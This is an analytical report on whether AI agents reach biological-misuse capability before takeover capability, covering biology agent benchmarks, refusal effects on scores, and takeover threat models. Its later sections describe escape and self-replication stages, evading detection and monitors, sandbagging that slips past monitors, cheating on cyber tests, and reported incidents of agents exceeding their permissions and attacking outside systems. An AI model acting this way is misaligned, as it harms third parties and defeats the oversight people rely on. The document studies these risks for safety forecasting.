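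Much modern biological design also depends on specialised programs that predict how proteins will behave or propose new proteins. These programs are hard to use without training, which limits who can misuse them. In the June 2026 RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether agents remove that obstacle. They used four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three that anyone can download (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

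In the first part of the study, agents had to name a suitable program for a job. On questions about what a program does, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they could choose from a list of 53. Scores dropped to roughly 30% to 70% on questions that described a realistic design goal. Refusals caused some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

In the second part, agents had to operate two programs, one that forecasts how viral proteins may evolve and one that designs proteins. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task, and the four hours allowed per attempt were ample. Most agents that agreed to try could do the work, though not every time. Failures often resulted from one small mistake, such as leaving out part of the input data. Grok 4.3 often gave up when it found its computer had no graphics chips, although its instructions said it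 didn't need them.

Lee and colleagues also wrote prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users with more expertise. More detail helped agents when the target was a harmless fluorescent protein but made them do worse when it was a viral protein. If that pattern is general, an expert biologist may not be able to tell in advance which facts an agent needs.

These results show that agents can get a non-specialist started with such programs. RAND scored how the agents used the programs and did no laboratory experiments, so the results don't show that the agents can design anything that works. A real design project would also need several programs in sequence, then filtering and laboratory tests of the results. However, each agent had only one prompt and nobody to correct it, so the study probably understates what a patient user could achieve with the same models.

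### Tasks as long as a research study

Most biology benchmarks for agents consist of isolated analyses. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test built from 20 published studies. The agent receives a study's raw data, research objective and guidance on methods, and has to reproduce the study's main results. The tasks include 138 results in total. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the longest ran for 24 hours.

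OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models, reproducing 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their scientific meaning. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, reproduced 47%. If a gap this small holds for other kinds of biology work, downloadable models may trail the best closed ones by less than the lag AISI cites.

Scores fell to 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, from about 0.35 on smaller ones. The pattern by number of steps is less simple:

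| Steps from the raw data | Results to reproduce | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56 | 0.30 |
| Two | 44 | 0.44 |
| Three or more | 38 | 0.24 |

The second row is higher than the first, which would not happen if errors only accumulated. Agents evidently found some opening steps inherently hard, perhaps because those steps involve the largest files. The drop at three or more steps fits with early mistakes spoiling later work. The weakest attempts also stopped too early or repeated a failing action about twice as often as attempts in general.

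*How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, a comparison by the biology benchmark maker LatchBio, separates long-task ability from knowledge more clearly. On short analyses of single-cell data, Claude Opus 5 scores 60.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 62.1%. On long analyses of how cells are arranged in tissue, they score 25.0% and 38.9%. Models with similar scores on short tasks can therefore be far apart on long ones, though length may not be the only cause here because the short and long tests cover different kinds of data.

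Scores on the long tests are also rising quickly. When LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* introduced its test of tissue data, the best agents scored 11.1%. The test has 24 problems, so a few lucky answers can move a score by several points, but luck alone can't explain the rise from 11.1% to 38.9%.

Even these long tests leave out much of what researchers do. BixBench3 tells the agent which analyses to run, so it doesn't test whether the agent can choose a worthwhile question. The LatchBio test doesn't prescribe methods, which may partly explain its lower scores. *OmicsBench* (2026) points out that such benchmarks usually put the entire objective in one prompt, whereas a scientist would give the agent instructions and feedback as the work went on.

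Company system cards now include some longer or more open-ended tests. ABC-Bench tasks have appeared in cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 description of a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. The model has to plan changes to three harmless organisms and then plan how to check that the changes worked. Another test in the card asks the model to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments by seven academics. This measures judgement about which experiments are worth doing, which short tasks barely test, but it rests on only 21 results. The laboratory test covers a longer workflow, but a simulation can't include contamination, faulty equipment or mislabelled tubes that its designers didn't think of.

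### How refusals distort the scores

Refusals affect agent tests even more than written ones, because a single refusal can end a task that has many steps. Evaluators also score refusals differently. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the average. Lee and colleagues stop the attempt at the first refusal, which usually makes it a failure. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, counts refusals as failures on BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of biological data analysis. A model that refuses half of its attempts and gets the rest right would score 100% under Liu and colleagues' method and 50% under Vals AI's.

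Scores that exclude refusals are more relevant to *t*<sub>M</sub>, which concerns what a system can do, not what its developer allows. But the remaining attempts may be the easier or less dangerous ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on DNA design covers less than half of its attempts.

On the dual-use task in ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, answered every time and scored 0.39. The newer Claude models and GPT-5.4 refused every time, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered and scored 0.78, twice Claude Sonnet 4's score.

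A model's tendency to refuse can also change after its release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered about 37% of harmless biology questions at first and about 57% in early November 2026. A benchmark score from October might therefore differ from one a month later even if the model's knowledge had not changed. Anthropic has also released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5, the form for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks, while Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted. A low biology score for Fable 5 would mostly measure the safeguards.

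### Why biology has no time horizon

METR's method requires tasks of many lengths and people who can finish them, because it measures a task's length by how long successful people take. Biology tests for agents usually lack both. ABC-Bench has only three tasks, and more than half of the experts made almost no progress on at least two of them. The 175 hours average nearly five hours per submission if the total includes the two submissions that the researchers excluded as incomplete, so the experts seem to have used almost all the time allowed.

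When most people run out of time, the results give only a minimum length for the task. A biologist who fails after five hours might have finished in six, or might never have finished. Averaging only the times of experts who succeeded would make the task look shorter than it is for a typical expert, so agents' time horizons would come out too low. Counting every failure as five hours would still underestimate the length.

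Harder tests make this problem worse. Up to five experts attempted each problem in BioMysteryBench, and some problems went unsolved, so those have no human completion time. Other benchmarks rely on estimates. GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 genomics problems, comes closest to a scale of long tasks, since its makers estimate that each would take an expert 10 to 40 hours without help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems to judge whether they were realistic and had an identifiable answer, but the review did not time experts solving them. Expert estimates can also be far off, as METR found with its own tasks.

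The 6.8 hours that agents spend on a BixBench3 task can't substitute for the time a person would need, because agents and people work at different speeds. But BixBench3 has one advantage over a time horizon, because it grades intermediate results and so gives some direct evidence of how failure builds up during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a curve fitted across many tasks, such as the one behind a time horizon, can't separate this buildup from differences between the tasks.

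Without data on how long biology tasks take humans, nobody can say how quickly the length of the tasks agents can complete in biology is doubling. Forecasts of agent-assisted misuse therefore use the doubling time from software or cyber tasks, which could be too short or too long for biology. Software can be checked automatically, which makes it easy for models to practise and may have sped up progress there. Biology might benefit from the same training later, as the rapid gains on LatchBio's long test suggest.

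### Does misuse become telling an agent to act?

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* gives the most direct argument against a lasting gap. In misuse, a person uses an AI to do harm, while in misalignment, an AI decides to do harm itself. Ngo expects this distinction, which seems natural while people use AIs as tools, to lose its value as AIs become agents, because once a person has given an agent a harmful task, the process will look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal.

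He supports this with parallels between the defences. Monitoring an AI's actions uses much of the same equipment as monitoring its users' requests. Testing whether an AI will suddenly change its behaviour is similar to testing whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it. He proposes that people worry instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

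Ngo's argument is about how to classify and prevent threats and includes no dates. But if misuse and takeover both depend on an agent's ability to work alone, the two capabilities should arrive closer together than we would expect from comparing quiz scores with time horizons.

The argument is strongest for projects that need long computer work beyond the user's skill. The agents in RAND's study could already operate programs that a non-specialist would struggle with. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* says agents may soon coordinate several such programs through much longer workflows, and it lists loss of control among the resulting risks. Active Site's trial gives another reason to expect agents to matter, since bad planning caused many of the novices to fail before manual skill became a factor. If an agent planned correctly and checked its own work, the novice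 would not have to spot the error. Misuse of this kind would grow with autonomy, as Ngo expects.

A weapons project run by a person may need less AI autonomy than a takeover would, because the person can restart an agent, correct it, pay for its computers and do the physical work. Lee and colleagues think that minor corrections from a user would have prevented many of the failures they saw. An AI trying to take control from people couldn't rely on them for such help, and it would also have to overcome their resistance. The safeguards differ too, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects against misuse by its users but does nothing about goals of its own.

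The argument fails where a person needs only advice. A trained virologist with a laboratory may have one problem that a model can diagnose in a few minutes with almost no autonomy. For such a person, misuse capability depends on the knowledge that the written tests measure. People have also been in charge in the real cases so far. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. This is only weak evidence about future agents, but the distinction Ngo wants to drop still describes the known cases.

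Ngo's own example is about states rather than terrorists. He notes that most of the worst biological weapons probably came, or would come, from states, which will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. A state programme already has scientists and laboratories, so an agent would be most useful for large amounts of design work, where Ngo's argument is strongest. But misuse capability concerns help to a small group, which a state weapons programme is not, so his best example has little effect on *t*<sub>M</sub>.

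It is also uncertain how far an agent's abilities carry over between fields. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed three studies of AI agency and found that none tested whether autonomy on programming tasks extends to work such as weapons engineering. BixBench3 partly tests this for ordinary biology. GPT-5.6 Sol was near the limit of METR's mostly software-based suite, yet it reproduced only about half of the BixBench3 results, even when given the methods. This suggests that its abilities carry over only partly.

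When misuse requires a long-running agent, the gap depends on how much less autonomy the weapons work requires than a takeover. If the weapons work required a quarter of the time horizon a takeover does, misuse capability would arrive two doublings earlier, or about eight months at the recent rate for software.

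## Tests and incidents that bear on takeover ability

Weapons work can need a quarter of the time horizon of a takeover only if a takeover has a required time horizon. Premise 2 relies on the same assumption by treating takeover as one very long autonomous task. Time horizons are measured on tasks that have clear instructions and where nobody tries to stop the agent. An AI attempting a takeover would have opponents. It might also start with much more access than a test gives it, if people had already put it to work on something important. A time horizon could therefore make takeover look either closer or further away than it is.

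### Motive, access and ability

In the Redwood Research post on misalignment risk, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why the risk rises as AIs become more capable. The first is that models that can do more reasoning in a form people can't read are more likely to end up deceiving and working against their developers, without the developers noticing or training it out. Greenblatt also expects new abilities to come increasingly from sources that make this more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

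When Greenblatt was writing, companies mostly kept AIs out of high-stakes work and had people check the output wherever a mistake would be serious. He expects companies to drop many of these limits and give AIs more access as they improve, because running them autonomously at a massive scale will be very productive.

More capable AIs are better at undermining human control. An AI could do this while still doing its assigned work, for instance by slowly weakening computer security or carefully sabotaging safety research, or it could escape from its developer. But Greenblatt points out that even if the developer were as reckless as possible and escape were very easy, the AI would still have to outcompete humanity, which is far harder.

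Takeover capability, as defined at the start, is what a system could do if it tried, so its arrival depends on access but not on motive. A model that already runs a company's servers needs less skill to seize them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that an AI could gain this kind of position without scheming, just as a clever middle manager who always cooperates can end up running the company if the chief executive is passive.

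### Greenblatt's risk estimates

Greenblatt's guesses of 5% and 25% belong to a series that starts with AIs that make AI research only three times as fast:

| What the AIs can do | Greenblatt's guess at the risk |
|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | about 0.25% |
| Make AI research 10 times as fast | about 5% |
| Just automate AI research fully | about 25% |

These percentages are one person's guesses. A figure of 5% means that the total danger from such AIs, including lesser harms, is about as bad as a 5% chance of AI takeover. He assumes a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

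The guesses combine motive, access and ability, so they don't directly give a date for takeover capability. If takeover made up nearly all of the danger, then

risk ≈ P(the AI tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries).

A 25% risk of takeover implies that AIs able to automate AI research would have at least a 25% chance of success if they all tried, and about 50% if only half did. Greenblatt's view therefore implies that such AIs would have a substantial chance of taking over if they tried. The 0.25% figure is harder to interpret, because the AI could be too weak to succeed or unlikely to try. However, Greenblatt expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, at least if models stop reasoning in readable text. He evidently thinks that limited ability and access do much to keep the early risk low.

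### Copying itself to other computers

RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks from AISI, tests the skills an AI would need to escape and run elsewhere. The skills fall into four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping access to them. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

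In AISI's results on 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to keep their access.

The average makes the whole process look easier than it is. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages, and no retries, would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it had a 90% chance at two stages and 30% at the other two, its average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only 7% of the time. Retries would improve these odds, though each failure would give someone another chance to notice. AISI thinks the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in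 sequence undetected.

AISI also reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, a finding about motive rather than ability.

All of these tests assume that the model does its best. Models can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, sometimes subtly enough that an automatic monitor misses it. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that reasoned in writing about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The search could miss a model that never wrote down its intention. If strong models did hide their abilities, *t*<sub>T</sub> could pass without any test showing it.

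### Attacks on simulated networks

Evaluators have tested AI's ability to break into computer systems more thoroughly than any other component of takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of isolated expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A real attack combines many such tasks, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An agent must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

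Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

The Opus 4.6 result is a useful check on time horizons. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as slowly as Opus 4.5's does, it should finish a 20-hour task about 43% of the time and fail ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because models often fail a particular task every time. But it suggests that a model can have a long enough measured horizon and still be unable to finish a long chain of dependent steps. The horizon was a poor guide only briefly, since Mythos Preview finished the simulation two months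 after Opus 4.6 came out.

The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimates, so a model's release date only roughly indicates when a capability emerged.

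Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. AISI told the models to attack and gave them network access. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but doesn't know whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the results may understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit.

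Epoch AI describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a reasonable answer to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of what the models could do, because a disaster also requires someone, or some AI, to attempt one.

### How much AI research AI does

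Research automation matters for takeover because it makes more capable models arrive sooner and gives AIs access to the systems that build their successors, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Anthropic has measured how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic admits that companies have no standard method for such counts and that AI systems help to rate AI work.

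A growing share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI took over a share *s* of the human working time at no cost, and everything else went on as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*).

With *s* at 26%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Greenblatt's 3-fold and 10-fold levels would require AI to remove 67% and 90% of the working time. Anthropic counted work rather than time, and Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

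In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review based on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, gave a higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

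The earlier finding of no sustained doubling is therefore out of date, though METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could help other developers go faster.

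Anthropic may already be close to Greenblatt's lowest level, a 3-fold speed-up, if that level refers to research alone. METR's figure of 1.9 covers all progress, including progress from growth in computing power, which METR is confident did not speed up. If half of the earlier progress came from computing power, research would have to be going 2.8 times as fast to produce 1.9 overall. Reaching Greenblatt's lowest level would put the risk at roughly a quarter of a percent on his estimate. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the higher levels may also arrive earlier than he thought.

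Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also warns that if each speed-up leads to another, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

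That extrapolation assumes that every part of the research can be automated. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a possible exception, since leading agents perform poorly on research questions without a fixed method. It allows that full automation may not require this ability. OpenAI's records show a similar pattern. Agents took on more coding and experiments between January and August 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they rarely did high-level planning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

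METR nevertheless saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. The speed-up can also be large before AI does everything. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Takeover capability could therefore come sooner even if its requirements were the same.

### Agents that left their tests

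In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing acted together outside their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

In the same summer, agents in a routine AISI cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do. In a separate simulation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

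These cases are better evidence about motive and access than about takeover capability. They show that agents sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers didn't allow, and that the measures meant to contain a test can fail. The agents were being tested on hacking, so they already had the tools and a reason to attack something. An agent doing ordinary office work might behave differently.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in an essay described by Fortune (2026) that misuse of agents is becoming harder to distinguish from misbehaviour by the agents themselves as models work alone for longer. Ngo similarly argues that misuse will come to consist of telling an agent to act. In these incidents, people told agents to attack, but the agents chose targets that nobody had approved.

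### From a break-in to lasting control

A takeover would require an AI to keep its plans secret, probably for months. An agent can set off an alarm in AISI's simulated networks and carry on, but one alarm might end a real takeover attempt. If each action had a one in a thousand chance of giving the AI away, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 actions undetected and less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000. Unlike a mistake in code, which an agent can often correct, detection can't be undone, and time horizons don't account for this at all.

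AI systems can act secretly more easily where people can't watch everything. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and over the month it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50. These figures show how much of the oversight already depends on other AI systems, but not how many harmful actions got past the monitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether oversight is keeping up as AI does more of the research, because capability benchmarks don't measure this.

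An AI would also need money and computing power. An escaped AI would have to acquire them, which is the part of RepliBench where models already do fairly well, at least in simplified form. An AI inside a company might have them from the start, and people are giving AI systems more access to both. AISI studied more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services and found that newer ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

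Physical means are harder to obtain. The closest test is "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network that includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems before reaching the machinery, and the newer version got through in three of ten attempts. Even so, disrupting machinery is much easier than keeping it running. To stay in control, an AI would need electricity, replacement chips and repairs. People now provide all of these, so it would need capable robots or many people willing to work for it.

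An AI attempting a takeover might use persuasion to recruit people. AISI found that larger models shift people's political views more in conversation, and that specially trained small models can rival larger ones. But changing someone's opinion on a political issue falls far short of getting them to help an AI against their own colleagues. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which could give people a reason to stop trusting them.

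People would also resist a takeover, and no published test measures how an AI would cope with that resistance over a long period. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI tightened security on its tests after its own incident. Attackers in a benchmark face the same network every time, but real defenders disconnect machines, change passwords and warn each other. AISI plans to add live monitoring and incident response to its simulated networks, which would show whether agents can beat defenders for hours or days.

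These requirements account for most of the gap Greenblatt describes between escape and takeover. If people keep control of the money, machines and power supply, an AI might need a time horizon far beyond a working month to take over. If companies and governments have already given AI systems that control, a short period of coordinated action might be enough, and the required horizon could be much lower than premise 2 suggests.

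## What reinforcement learning on long tasks does to each trend

How soon AI systems reach the time horizon a takeover requires, whatever that is, depends largely on how developers train them. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly relied on agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks. This training seems to lengthen time horizons faster than it adds knowledge, which would narrow the gap between misuse and takeover. But it also makes models' existing knowledge more useful to an attacker, which would widen the gap. It can also make a model more willing to break rules, and the gains from this training may slow as it takes up a larger share of developers' computing power.

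### How the training works

Training happens in an environment, which is a set of actions the model can take and the simulated surroundings it acts on, such as a folder of files or a copy of a website. Each task has written instructions and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give the example of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb.

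Coding tasks are the most common kind. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 of them. In 1,000, the model receives a real software project and a request for a change. Hidden tests that failed before the change must pass afterwards, and tests that passed before must still pass. In the other 700, the model must produce something in a working computer system, and hidden checks written by experts grade the result.

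The model attempts each task many times, often 64 or 128. The grader gives each attempt a reward *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training procedure then compares each reward with the average for that task, *r̄*, and adjusts the model's weights:

change in weights ∝ Σ (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) × ∇ log π(attempt<sub>i</sub>)

Here π(attempt<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model assigned to everything it wrote in that attempt, and ∇ log π is the adjustment that would make that attempt more likely. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is about 0.03, so each success gets a weight of +0.97 and each failure −0.03. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing.

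For this reason, the developers and suppliers that Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Some would drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

That requirement makes very long tasks difficult to train on. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task, 64 attempts will include at least one success 47% of the time. At a 0.1% chance, that falls to 6%. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, an agent would complete about 21% of tasks ten times as long as its time horizon, which is plenty to learn from. On Toby Ord's alternative curve, it would complete only 0.1% of them. If Ord's curve is closer to the truth, developers have to lengthen tasks gradually or reward partial progress. Rewarding partial progress also helps show which steps mattered, which a single pass or fail after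 hundreds of steps doesn't.

### Why software suits it and laboratory work does not

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the recent importance of reinforcement learning partly to "verifiable rewards", meaning that a program can check whether an answer is right, as it can in mathematics and code. Code also runs quickly, and a computer can be reset to the same state before every attempt.

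Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, 64,000 attempts in total. If checking an attempt takes a minute, 1,000 computers can check them all in about an hour. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratory benches would need 64 weeks, and people or robots would have to run the experiments. The results would also be less reliable as rewards, because contamination can ruin an experiment even when the model's plan was sound.

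Tasks are cheap by comparison. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and the company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 per task on computing during training. High prices for laboratory work would limit how much practice a model could get, though they wouldn't stop a company willing to pay.

Some work in biology avoids this difficulty. Programs can check many analyses of biological data, and a written troubleshooting question can have an answer key. Barber and Denain say Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, is one of several that probably involve creating environments or tasks. A model can practise planning an experiment on a computer more easily than carrying it out, and 31 of 60 novices in Active Site's trial went wrong in planning. Reinforcement learning could therefore remove one of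 the novices' main obstacles without training a model on physical experiments.

### Longer tasks without many new facts

In pretraining, a model learns from every token it predicts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at 16 bits of information per token early in training, falling to a few bits once training is well underway. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. At three bits per token, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would provide 30,000 bits, while a graded attempt of the same length would provide at most one.

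Reinforcement learning is a very slow way to teach a model facts about viruses. It is better suited to habits that help with many tasks, such as checking work or trying another approach after a failure, because the model already does these things some of the time and training makes them more common.

The evidence from deployed models mostly fits this account. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that scaling up reinforcement learning allowed models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of computing. It attributes this largely to models making good use of longer outputs. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, likewise says the training keeps models coherent for longer, which makes agents possible.

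Autonomy also kept growing quickly once developers began scaling up this training, while scores on written tests rose slowly. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 a year later, OpenAI's score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 43.8% to 52.0%. Over the same year, the longest time horizon on METR's chart rose from about two hours to at least 16 hours. The two measures use different units, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap closed.

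Reinforcement learning still raises scores on knowledge tests. Epoch AI found that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions, although OpenAI hadn't used much more computing to train it. o1 probably reasoned better about facts it had already learned. Models had surpassed AISI's biologists in early 2024, before OpenAI released any reasoning model, so pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning were enough to give them a lead, which reinforcement learning then extended.

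### Stored knowledge becomes easier to use

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using old ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this depends on how likely the model was to give a good answer before training. If good answers were possible but rare, reward can make them common. If the model almost never gave one in ordinary attempts, reward has to be combined with something such as search or feedback from tools. If the model lacks the necessary information, reward won't help without a new source of it.

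A model that has read the virology literature but gives inconsistent advice could become a much better adviser without learning any more virology. An agent that learns to search databases could also find facts it did not learn in pretraining. Both changes would bring forward *t*<sub>M</sub>, the date of misuse capability.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied how the improvement happens. They trained two downloadable models, with about 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, one of them, Qwen, used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. In 12.7% of its answers, it used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Training had mostly changed which strategies the model chose, making some that had been rare or absent more common.

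Their theory explains why this can help with one subject and harm another. In a simplified model, training leaves only the strategies that the training problems favour most, and keeps their relative frequencies. The chance of choosing a valid strategy on a new problem is then

(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (original probability of all favoured strategies).

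For example, suppose a model facing a biology problem calculates 50% of the time, recalls a similar case 30% of the time and tests possible causes one by one 20% of the time. Training on mathematics and code favours calculating and testing causes. If this training eliminated recall entirely, the model's chance of choosing a strategy that works would rise from 20% to 29% (0.2/0.7) if only testing causes works, but fall from 30% to zero if only recall works. Real training doesn't go this far, but it can raise or lower that chance.

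Cheng and colleagues found both effects. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but didn't produce general gains elsewhere. Training the two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems moved their performance in opposite directions on many other tasks. On a hard science test, a version of Qwen trained to imitate worked solutions did better than the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

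*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) also tests transfer to science, by training small models on scientific argumentation, such as identifying claims and the evidence for them. Learning from examples of reasoning produced the largest gains on finding and classifying evidence, and the effect of subsequent reinforcement learning varied by task. The models still improved substantially during reinforcement learning on one set of questions excluded from that stage, which is some evidence of transfer within science.

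Companies sell far larger models than these and train them on a much wider mix of tasks, so transfer may be better in those models. But the results make it risky to assume that an agent's ability at biology grows in step with its ability at software, as GPT-5.6 Sol's mixed performance on BixBench3 also suggests. Companies can also train directly on biology tasks, in which case misuse capability wouldn't depend on transfer from coding.

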